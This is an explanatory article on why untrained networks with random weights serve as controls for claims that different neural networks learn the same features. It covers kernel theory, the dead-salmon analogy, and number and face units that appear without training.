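# Untrained neural networks as controls for claims that different networks learn the same features

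## What does an untrained network control for?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. The output depends on the network's weights, often millions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training to fit data. Researchers who compare separately trained networks often report that the networks have learned the same features or the same representation of the world. An untrained network still has its random starting weights and has learned nothing. If two untrained networks also agree under the same comparison, learning cannot be the cause of that agreement. Untrained networks therefore control for agreement that doesn't come from learning, much as a placebo in a drug trial controls for improvement that doesn't come from the drug.

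### Weights, seeds and features

One experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. All four had the same architecture, which is the fixed design of layers and connections. Each had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and outputs a simple function of the sum, called its activation. For example, one weight in the first layer might set how strongly a red pixel in the top left corner of a filter raises or lowers a unit's activation.

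Before training, a program sets a network's weights at random, commonly by drawing them from a bell curve centered on zero. These starting weights are called the initialization. A number called the seed determines the draws, so two networks with the same design but different seeds start with entirely different weights. Li and colleagues started their four networks from four different initializations.

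Training then changes the weights in many small steps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic step as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, L measures how badly the network does its task, the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill. At the end, the four networks of Li and colleagues classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the test photographs correctly. Scores this close invite the question of whether the four networks also work alike inside.

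To study a network's internals, researchers record its representations. A layer's representation of a photograph is the list of activations the layer produces for it. In the first fully connected layer of these networks, the list has 4,096 entries. A feature is a property of the input that a unit or a direction (a weighted combination of units) responds to. The best-known examples are curve detectors, which in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each detector responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

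### Three versions of the universality claim

Universality is the claim that different networks develop the same features or the same representational structure. It has at least three versions, which differ in what has to match.

Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations over the ImageNet validation photographs, then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. When the researchers allowed each unit only one partner, many pairs stayed the same, but some units ended up with a partner whose activations barely correlated with theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a match. They called the learning of the same features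 by different networks convergent learning, and found that the networks share a core of features, while some rarer ones appear in one network and not in another.

A second version of the claim concerns feature directions. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that analogous features, and analogous circuits of weights connecting them, form across models and tasks. They define a feature as a direction, so it need not correspond to a single unit. They had found curve detectors in four families of vision model, along with detectors for places where fine detail borders on a smooth area, and had seen some low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet. They called universality a speculative claim and their evidence anecdotal. They also saw a problem with correlations of the kind Li and colleagues used, which is that different features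 can be active on many of the same photographs, as detectors for fur texture and dog bodies will be.

The most ambitious version drops both units and directions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare only which inputs a network places close together. They describe a representation f by its kernel,

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

a table holding the inner product of the representations for every pair of inputs. Two networks agree to the extent that their tables agree. Because the table has the same size however many units a layer has, the method can compare networks of any design. With captioned pictures it can even compare a vision model that receives the pictures with a language model that receives the captions. Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that those with better results on a battery of other tasks were more like one another,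 and that better language models were more like vision models. They conjectured that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named it after Plato's ideal forms.

Two networks can have identical similarity structure without sharing a single unit. Rotating all the representations in a layer together preserves every inner product, and therefore the kernel, but makes each new unit a blend of the old ones. So evidence for the Platonic version is not evidence for the version Li and colleagues tested.

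All three are still under discussion. Simon and colleagues list universal representations among the signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging, but they add that nobody fully knows how far the convergence extends. They also say the convergence depends heavily on the choice of similarity measure, citing *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related criticism that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only under the nearest-neighbor measure Huh and colleagues chose.

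### Four sources of agreement

Suppose two trained networks get a high similarity score. Learning is one possible reason, and there are three others.

Networks that receive the same inputs can have similar representations because the inputs themselves have structure. In a set of photographs, for example, night scenes are dark and snowfields are bright. Almost any smooth function of the pixels will place two night scenes closer to each other than to a snowfield, so two such functions will share this pattern even if they have nothing else in common.

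Two networks may also share an architecture and an initialization scheme. Convolutional networks, for example, all apply small filters at every position in the image, so they tend to preserve the same local information and blur the same details. Chance can also produce agreement. Simon and colleagues point out that in simple networks built from random features, the law of large numbers is enough to make kernels converge. Each random unit contributes to the similarity of two inputs, and with enough units the average is nearly the same whatever the seed.

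The measuring procedure also contributes to the measured similarity, most obviously when it involves a search. Li and colleagues matched each first-layer unit with the best of 96 candidates in the other network, and the largest of 96 correlations will usually be well above zero even if the units are unrelated. Their best matches, near 1, are much too high to be explained this way, but the ones near 0.3 are harder to interpret. Similarity scores for whole layers have a related problem, since some are high for unrelated representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, raises this worry about the Platonic hypothesis, suggesting that part of the reported alignment may come from a growing number of possible spurious correlations rather than from a common reality.

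The remaining difference between a trained and an untrained network is learning, which is what universality claims are about. Huh and colleagues give three explanations for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best available solution, and deep networks favor simple fits to their data. All three depend on training, so they don't apply to an untrained network.

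An untrained network isolates the contribution of learning to the score. The researcher takes the same architecture, draws new random weights using the same initialization scheme, feeds in the same photographs and runs the same scoring code, so only the learning is missing. The resulting score is the untrained baseline. If the two trained networks differ in design, each needs its own untrained counterpart.

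Even when researchers apply the control well, a score above the baseline does not separate the effects of the training data, the task and the optimization method, all of which count as "learning" here. Two networks trained on ImageNet may agree because of something peculiar to ImageNet, which would be a much smaller finding than convergence on reality. The effects of the four sources also need not be additive, because training can overwrite structure that the random weights supplied.

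### The dead salmon

Researchers who argue for this kind of control often cite *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

Bennett and colleagues then analyzed the scan in a way that was common at the time, with a separate statistical test for each voxel, a small cube of tissue in the image. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. At their threshold of p < 0.001, that many tests on pure noise would produce about 130 false positives on average. The analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at very lenient thresholds.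 Every major software package offered such corrections, but only 74 percent of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. The paper won an Ig Nobel Prize, and according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, it changed a lot about how researchers think about corrections in brain imaging.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (December 2025) argued that research on the inner workings of neural networks produces false positives like the brain activity that a scan once appeared to show in a dead salmon. They collected cases in which standard methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The methods range from maps of the pixels that supposedly matter for a decision to searches for whole algorithms inside a network. They also gave BERT, a language model, random weights, fed it 300 sentences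 from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main axes of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a small model trained to predict that label from the activations, did better than guessing.

The comparison with the salmon is a useful warning, but the two cases fail for different reasons. The salmon's active voxels were noise, since no information about the photographs reached its tissue, and a correction for multiple tests removed them. A random BERT's activations do contain information about the sentences. Each word enters as its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence still carries traces of which words were in it, and "awful" and "wonderful" appear in different reviews. That signal is real, and more data would only make it more significant. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem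 in interpretability is more fundamental than an omitted correction. In their view, the recorded activations often fit several incompatible explanations equally well.

A similarity score above chance is weak evidence that two networks learned the same features. Researchers often estimate chance with a permutation null: they shuffle how inputs are paired across the two networks, which breaks any relation between the representations, and compute the score again. A real score above the shuffled ones rules out the hypothesis that the representations are unrelated. But hardly anyone believed that about two networks that had processed the same photographs, since the photographs alone would relate them. A score above the untrained baseline rules out an explanation a skeptic might hold, that this architecture would have produced the same agreement on these inputs without any training. In a hypothetical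 case where two trained networks have a similarity of 0.60, shuffled inputs give 0.05, and untrained networks give 0.50, the trained pair is 0.55 above chance but only 0.10 above the untrained baseline.

Comparing probes with untrained networks instead of random guessing can change the conclusion. Méloux and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with a trained BERT and 1,000 sentences, and probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of the model with fresh random weights. No layer of the trained model did statistically significantly better than these copies, though the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. Méloux and colleagues warn that this does not prove the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already present in the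 input word vectors, so random networks have it too.

Some findings easily pass this control. Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for information about spatial location. Probes on random versions of the model again recovered some of this information, but by the final layers the trained model scored far higher, with a z-score of about 25.

Huh and colleagues' best-known number also needs a reference point. Their alignment score between language and vision models rises with the quality of the language model but reaches only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement. Scoring the same models before training would show how much of the 0.16, if any, does not depend on training.

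## Why do random weights already produce structure?

A network with random weights still produces activations that depend on its input. The weights stay fixed after initialization, so the same photograph always gives the same activations, and similar photographs usually give similar ones. For simple networks, mathematicians can calculate how similar the activations will be, and the result hardly depends on the random seed.

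### Random projections preserve distances

The simplest random layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random weights and does nothing else. This operation is called a random projection. In 1984 Johnson and Lindenstrauss found that it roughly preserves distances, a fact they needed, according to *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021), for a theorem about extending functions. *Tensorized Random Projections* (2020) gives the modern form. Take m points and a matrix A with k rows, whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With high probability, the projection f(x) = Ax/√k satisfies

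(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v, provided k is at least a constant times log(m)/ε². Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the points and ε is the error one is willing to accept. The number of values that describe each point doesn't appear in the condition, so the result holds for photographs with 150,000 pixel values as well as for much smaller inputs.

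*Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains this as an averaging effect. For a vector v of length 1, each of the k outputs is a sum of v's entries with random weights, so it is a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The squared length of the output is the sum of the squares of these k draws. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is √(2/k), which is about 2 percent for a layer with 4,096 units, like the fully connected ones in the networks of Li and colleagues. Because the projection is linear, the same argument applies to the difference between two inputs, and so to the distance between them.

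Lengths and distances together determine inner products, so the projection also roughly preserves the kernel. Two night scenes with similar pixel values stay close after projection. Other structure also survives. If each input is a mix of a few ingredients from a long list, its projection is the same mix of the projected ingredients. But two pictures of dogs whose pixels have little in common stay about as far apart as they were before.

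### A wide random layer approximates a fixed kernel

Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each sum. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) lists the resulting kernel for several functions, including ReLU, for which the derivation takes only a few steps.

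Let x and y be two inputs of length 1 with an angle θ between them, so their cosine similarity is cos θ. A unit has a weight vector w whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the part of w that lies in the plane through x and y affects the unit's weighted sums for these inputs. The distribution of w is the same in every direction, so this part is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. If its length is r and its angle to x is φ, the weighted sums are r cos φ for x and r cos(φ + θ) for y.

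After the ReLU, the product of the two outputs differs from zero only if both sums are positive, which happens when φ lies between −π/2 and π/2 − θ. The average of r² is 2, one for each dimension of the plane. The expected product is therefore

2 · (1/2π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ + θ) dφ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π,

where the integral runs over that range. For a single input the expected square of the output is 1/2, because the ReLU sets half of the cases to zero. Dividing by 1/2 gives the cosine after a very wide layer:

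κ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

At 60° the sine is 0.866 and the second term is 2.094 × 0.5 = 1.047. Their sum divided by π is 1.913/π = 0.609. At 90° the second term is zero and the result is 1/π, or 0.318.

| Angle between inputs | Cosine before the layer | Cosine after a very wide random ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 |
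| 120° | −0.5 | 0.109 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The formula contains no weights, so it gives the same values for every seed. These values fall steadily as the angle grows, so for inputs of equal length, a photograph's nearest neighbors before the layer are also its nearest neighbors after it. A nearest-neighbor measure like the one Huh and colleagues used would count this as agreement between two networks.

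A real layer has a finite number of units, m. Its inner product for x and y is an average of m independent products, one per unit, so its random error shrinks as 1/√m. For perpendicular inputs, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.74/√m. The typical difference between two seeds is √2 times larger, about 1.04/√m, or roughly 0.10 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000.

Daniely and colleagues extend the argument to networks with many layers, including convolutional ones. The architecture alone determines a kernel, computed layer by layer. For ReLU networks, a width of about (depth)²/ε², times a logarithmic factor, is enough to put a random network's similarity for a pair of inputs within ε of that kernel, with high probability. Two networks that are each within ε of the same kernel are within 2ε of each other, so wide untrained networks with the same architecture but different seeds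 must have nearly the same similarity structure. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) also measured this agreement directly. The weights don't have to come from a bell curve. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) note in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* that other researchers have derived the same limit for other distributions.

If a convergence study finds that wider trained networks agree more than narrow ones, part of the trend may come from width alone, because wider untrained networks also agree more. Networks with different designs have different kernels, but they can still agree before training. In a wide, fully connected ReLU network of any depth, the similarity of two inputs of equal length decreases as the angle between them grows, so a shallow and a deep network would rank an input's neighbors in the same order.

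It is tempting to credit random layers with more than this. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, claimed that they treat points from the same class differently from points in different classes, by shrinking small angles' distances the most. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, redid the calculation and found a sign error. For inputs of length 1, the expected squared distance after a ReLU layer is

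½‖x − y‖² − (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

where the earlier paper had a plus. The squared distance ends up between a quarter and a half of what it was, and it shrinks more when the angle is large: to 0.39 of its former value at 60° and to 0.34 at 90°. Points in different classes usually have larger angles between them, so the layer slightly weakens the contrast between classes. Whatever grouping the data had survives in compressed form, and the layer adds no grouping by meaning.

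### Convolution and pooling add tuning and tolerance

In a fully connected random network, the similarity between two representations depends on a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the whole inputs. Shifting a photograph of a fence by a few pixels can change it a great deal by this measure, even though it looks the same. Convolutional networks with pooling are less sensitive to such shifts, even with random weights.

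Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, asked why networks with random weights had done so well in earlier experiments. In one, by Jarrett and colleagues, a linear classifier recognized 53 percent of the objects in a standard collection using the outputs of a single layer of random filters. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2 percent.

Saxe and colleagues analyzed a unit that slides a filter across a patch of the image, squares each response and adds up the squares. They proved that for any filter, including a random one, the image that activates this unit most, among all images with the same total energy, is a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. The stripes have the spacing and orientation that are strongest in the filter, and shifting them doesn't change the response.

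The proof treats both filter and image as sums of striped patterns with different frequencies. Convolution multiplies the strength of each frequency in the image by its strength in the filter. Squaring and adding the results makes the unit's activation a weighted sum of the image's energy at each frequency. If the image's total energy is fixed, activation is highest when all of that energy is at the frequency with the largest weight. A random filter contains many frequencies of similar strength, but one is still the strongest, so the unit is selective for frequency and tolerant of shifts without any training. The result holds only if the filter's strongest component isn't uniform brightness. It is exact when the filter wraps around the edges of the patch, and for ordinary convolution the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n on patches of n by n pixels.

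To test whether convolution mattered, Saxe and colleagues built non-convolutional versions of 11 architectures, with a different random filter at every location. The convolutional versions were on average 3.8 percentage points more accurate on NORB, a set of object photographs, and 1.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The non-convolutional versions still did better than a classifier that worked from raw pixels. Training helped every architecture. The best trained network reached 59.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.2 percent for the best random one, but many trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. Saxe and colleagues recommended reporting random-weight performance, which is an untrained baseline, to separate the contribution of the architecture from that of learning.

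Part of this effect appears to require pooling. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) compares random convolutional networks that use the same filter at every location with networks that use a different filter at each location. Without pooling, the two kinds have identical kernels as the number of filters goes to infinity, so sharing the filter has no effect on the similarity structure in that limit.

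*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) also demonstrates what the convolutional design contributes. The method starts with a convolutional network that outputs an image, gives it random weights and a fixed input of random noise, and adjusts the weights until the output resembles one damaged photograph. The network receives no other image. If the adjustment stops early enough, the output is a repaired version of the photograph. On nine noisy color images, the method reached 31.00 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity when several outputs were averaged, close to the 31.42 of a strong hand-designed method. On small images enlarged fourfold, it scored 29.90, against 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on other images.

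The method works because the network fits some images much faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to four targets: a natural photograph, the same photograph with noise, the same photograph with its pixels scrambled, and pure noise. The network matched the first two far sooner than the others. When fitted to a noisy photograph, it reproduces the scene first and the noise later. For one compressed image, the network's output looked clean after 2,400 steps but included the compression errors after 50,000.

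The deep image prior demonstrates an inductive bias of the architecture combined with gradient descent. The weights change to fit the damaged image, although people often cite this as a result about untrained networks, and Ulyanov and colleagues use that word too. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) connects the result to the kernel argument. As the number of channels (filters per layer) grows, the prior approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values follow joint bell curves. The correlation between two pixels in this process depends only on their relative position, and the architecture fixes it before fitting begins.

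### Random networks usually compute simple functions

The kernel argument implies that two wide networks with different seeds will agree, but they could agree on something uninteresting, such as a kernel that makes every input equally dissimilar to every other. How much of the data's structure survives depends on how smoothly the network's output changes with its input.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for small networks with two inputs and one output. They plotted each network's output over a grid of points as a grayscale picture and measured the picture's complexity in three ways: the average frequency of its waves, the average order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how much a standard compression method could shrink it. The three measures largely agreed.

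Nearly every random network with ReLU units computed a simple, slowly varying function, and adding layers or enlarging the weights made almost no difference. These networks can compute complex functions, but only with precise combinations of weights that random draws almost never produce.

Not all neural networks have this property. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity for every activation function, while multiplying activations together, as attention layers do, raised it. The number of units had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, and its pictures looked like white noise. They say it was practically useless even after training.

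They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, a language model. They drew new random weights 1,000 times. Each time, they gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word) and let it generate 100 more, always choosing the most likely next token. The sequences were relatively easy to compress. Switching to ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex.

The untrained counterpart of a trained network must therefore also share its activation function and residual connections. The bias can also carry over into training. Teney and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a task based on modular arithmetic, which differed in how rapidly the correct answer changed with the input. ReLU networks generalized only on the slowest-changing version. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the activations.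 Two trained ReLU networks may therefore resemble each other partly because both began with the same bias toward slow variation.

### Where the wide-network theory stops

The first difficulty is that depth makes a random network's representations of different inputs more alike. For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine between their representations is 0.318 after one ReLU layer, 0.494 after two, 0.605 after three and about 0.87 after ten. In a very deep random network, the representations of nearly all inputs point the same way. Daniely and colleagues note that the kernel of a fully connected network degenerates like this for any nonlinear activation function.

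In networks of realistic width, the collapse is faster and varies from seed to seed. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) derives how the angle θ between two inputs changes from layer to layer in a network with n units per layer. In the infinite-width theory, the angle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/depth, with no randomness. At finite width, it shrinks exponentially, and each layer adds a variance of about 8/n to the logarithm of sin²θ. After 30 layers of 256 units, the accumulated variance is about 0.94, so the angle in one network can easily be 1.6 times the angle in another. Jakub and Nica checked their formulas against 5,000 random networks of this width. The infinite-width theory predicts the angle poorly once the depth is comparable to the width.

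Attention layers, the distinctive part of the transformers behind most current language models, are a problem for a different reason. An attention layer replaces each token's representation with a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. To find the weights, it computes a score for each pair of tokens from two random projections and converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Several copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own weight matrices.

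Each head has only one score for a given pair of tokens, however wide the layer is, so the randomness in that score does not average out. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) shows that at infinite width these scores follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariances depend only on the kernel of the preceding layer. Each seed therefore makes its own draw from the same distribution. Sakai and colleagues proved that the layer's averages over units converge to values that still depend on this draw, so two very wide untrained transformers need not have the same kernel. Adding heads reduces the difference, and *Infinite attention* (2020) shows that the output becomes Gaussian as the number of heads grows, but Sakai and colleagues point out that practical models typically have between 1 and 128 heads.

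The size of the initial weights determines how much the random attention scores matter. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, found a sharp threshold for very long texts. For 1,024 unrelated tokens, their formula gives a threshold at a score standard deviation of about 3.7, although the transition is more gradual at that length. Below the threshold, every token attends almost equally to all the others. The seed then has little influence on the attention weights, but the averaging makes all the tokens alike, a failure known as rank collapse. Above the threshold, each token attends to a few others selected by the random weights, so the seed should matter most there. Strong residual connections prevent rank collapse because they carry each token's own representation forward. In an untrained BERT that processed short stories, the measured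 similarity between tokens closely followed the theory. However, the theory describes tokens within one network and doesn't predict how closely networks with different seeds agree.

The other main part of a transformer, an ordinary network that processes each token separately, fits the older theory better. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) uses the fact that, at large width, the covariance between this network's random outputs for two tokens depends only on the tokens' inner product. An untrained transformer combines parts that are nearly the same for every seed with attention scores that aren't, so researchers have to measure the resulting agreement between seeds for the model they are studying.

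### Individual units need not match

In the limit that Sakai and colleagues describe, sums that come from different weight matrices have zero covariance. Across random draws, the units of one untrained network are therefore uncorrelated with the units of another. The kernels of two wide networks can still agree, just as two polls of 10,000 voters can give nearly the same result with no respondents in common.

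Individual pairs of units can still correlate by chance. Suppose the inputs vary equally along 100 independent directions, and each unit computes a random weighted sum. The correlation between two such units is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, but the best match among 4,096 candidates will be around 0.35. In photographs, a few directions, such as overall brightness, account for much of the variation, so chance matches can be considerably stronger. Random weights can thus produce nearly all of the agreement that a kernel comparison measures, as well as some pairs with fairly high correlations in a unit-by-unit comparison.

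## Do untrained networks contain units tuned to faces, numbers or places?

Two untrained networks rarely share individual units, but each may still contain units of a familiar type. Neuroscientists often classify brain cells by what makes them fire. A face cell fires more for faces than for other objects, and a place cell fires when an animal is in one part of a room. Untrained networks also contain units of these types, sometimes more of them than trained networks do. Finding the same cell types in artificial networks can therefore look like evidence that different systems arrive at the same features, even when the networks have learned nothing.

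### Number units

Much of this work responds to a result about a trained network. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, trained a convolutional network on ImageNet and then gave it 336 images of dots, 21 for each of 16 numbers from 1 to 30. Area and density usually vary along with number, as Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, so the images came in three sets. One set had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used various shapes spread over an equal area.

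Nasr and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on each of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer. This test estimates how much a unit's activation depends on the number of dots, on the image set, and on the combination of the two. A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant at p < 0.01 and the other two effects were not. Of the units tested, 3,601 (9.6 percent) passed. Each unit's average activation was highest at a preferred number and fell off gradually on either side, as it does in monkey neurons. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small network to judge from these units alone whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

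*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 percent of the units passed. The average tuning curves of these units also resembled those of monkey neurons. One NeurIPS reviewer wondered how confident researchers can be that the tuning curves they measure in real neurons have anything to do with number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network for visual object recognition* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021), which used displays of 0 to 4 dots, also found that more units passed before training (16.91 percent) than after it (10.47 percent).

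Another group found number units in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. In an early version of this work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet within each layer. Shuffling destroys the filters but keeps the sizes of the trained weights, so this network was not strictly untrained. Kim and colleagues followed in 2021 with a study of randomly initialized networks. According to the summary in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* (2024), they explained that number tuning can come from adding up the activity of units that respond more as number increases and units that respond less.

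Suppose, for example, that for one to five dots, one unit outputs 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and another outputs 2, 2, 2, 1, 0. A unit in the next layer that adds them outputs 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, so it is tuned to three dots, although neither of its inputs is. Those inputs could simply be responding to the amount of edge or brightness in the image. The trained network may not work this way, however. Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.5 percent of its final-layer units simply rose or fell with number, and that ignoring all such units left the tuning of the others much the same.

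### How a threshold produces tuned units

If all 37,632 units varied randomly from image to image, with no relation to number, about 1 percent would still show a significant effect of number, and 99 percent of those would pass each of the other two requirements. The expected count is 37,632 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 369 number-selective units.

Every one of them would have a preferred number, because one of the 16 averages has to be the highest. If a unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 21 images has a standard error of 1/√21, or 0.22. The highest of 16 such averages is typically 1.77 standard errors, or 0.39, above the true mean. Averaging the responses of units with the same preferred number would therefore produce a clear peak at that number, but the peak would disappear on new images.

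But pure noise can't explain the published shares. Zhang and Wu's 12.8 percent is about 4,800 units, 13 times the number expected by chance. Noise would also produce an isolated peak, whereas the units' responses decline gradually on both sides of the peak. That decline makes sense if the units compute smooth functions of the image, as random ReLU networks usually do, because a display of 14 dots looks much like a display of 16.

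The test's weak point is its requirement that the image set have no significant effect. A unit can meet this requirement because the appearance of the dots doesn't affect its response, or because there are too few images to detect the effect. The original test used seven images for each combination of number and image set. When Zhang and Wu used 20, only about 2 percent of the trained network's units passed, and with 80 none did. The share in the untrained network also fell steeply.

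Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images relative to the number of units. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the units were chance findings, about 1 percent would still pass with any number of images. The fall to zero suggests that the units' activations depend on the appearance of the dots, and that larger samples make this detectable. The test is strict, since with enough images even a trivial effect of appearance disqualifies a unit, but units can pass it. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, 68.4 percent of its units passed, and about 60 percent still did with 100 images per combination.

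Nasr and Nieder's later result complicates this criticism. They used 600 images for 15 combinations, an average of 40 each, and still found that more than 10 percent of the trained network's units were selective. However, the numbers they tested included zero, and a blank screen differs from a screen with dots in many ways besides number. Zero was the preferred number of 20 percent of the selective units in the trained network and 32.6 percent in the untrained one.

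### Face units hold up on new images

The evidence for face units is less vulnerable to selection effects. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grayscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They matched the categories for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other category (p < 0.001, uncorrected for multiple tests).

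On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer passed, or about 0.58 percent. If the units responded at random, a single comparison at this threshold would favor faces in about 22 of them, and requiring units to favor faces over all five other categories would leave fewer. Only 0.008 percent of units in the first layer were face units, and the share rose with each layer. The share changed little when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5 to 200 percent of the usual value.

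Baek and colleagues selected the units using 200 images per category, then tested them on held-out faces and on faces from three other sources. The units again responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. They responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept the texture of a face but not its layout, so patches of skin or hair can't explain the tuning. They also responded less to inverted faces.

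These results are consistent with the face-tuned units acting as coarse face templates. A random weighted sum will sometimes have positive weights roughly where an average face is light and negative weights roughly where it is dark. Baek and colleagues reconstructed the images that most activate the face-tuned units, and these correlated with the face photographs more than the images reconstructed for other units did. The reconstructed images match a blurred average face, since two individual faces in the set barely correlate pixel by pixel.

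Besides faces, untrained networks had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the last convolutional layer had more selective units (correlation 0.585). Tuned units are therefore most likely for categories whose images already resemble one another and differ from images of other categories.

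Baek and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect faces from the units' activations and tested it on new images. It did nearly as well with 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units, and better than with 465 units that weren't selective for anything. But a classifier that used only units selective for other categories could also detect faces, so the face-selective units aren't necessary for the task.

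### Place, border and head-direction units

An animal's border cells fire near walls, and its head-direction cells fire when it faces a particular way. Luo, Mok and Love looked for these types and for place cells in networks designed to recognize objects (*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, 2024). They built a virtual laboratory and captured views in 24 directions from each of 289 locations. They fed the views to trained and untrained versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and of a vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions.

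Luo and colleagues classified units using descriptive thresholds, not significance tests. A place unit needed at least one patch of high activity on the map of the room, no larger than half the room. For border units, they compared activity near each wall with activity in the center, and for head-direction units, they measured how strongly activity concentrated around one direction. Many units met at least one criterion, most showed a mixture of types, and untrained networks had such units too.

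Units meet these criteria easily because their activation tends to vary smoothly with location. One step across the room changes the view slightly, so it usually changes a unit's activation slightly. The locations where activation is high therefore form patches, which count as place fields if they are a suitable size.

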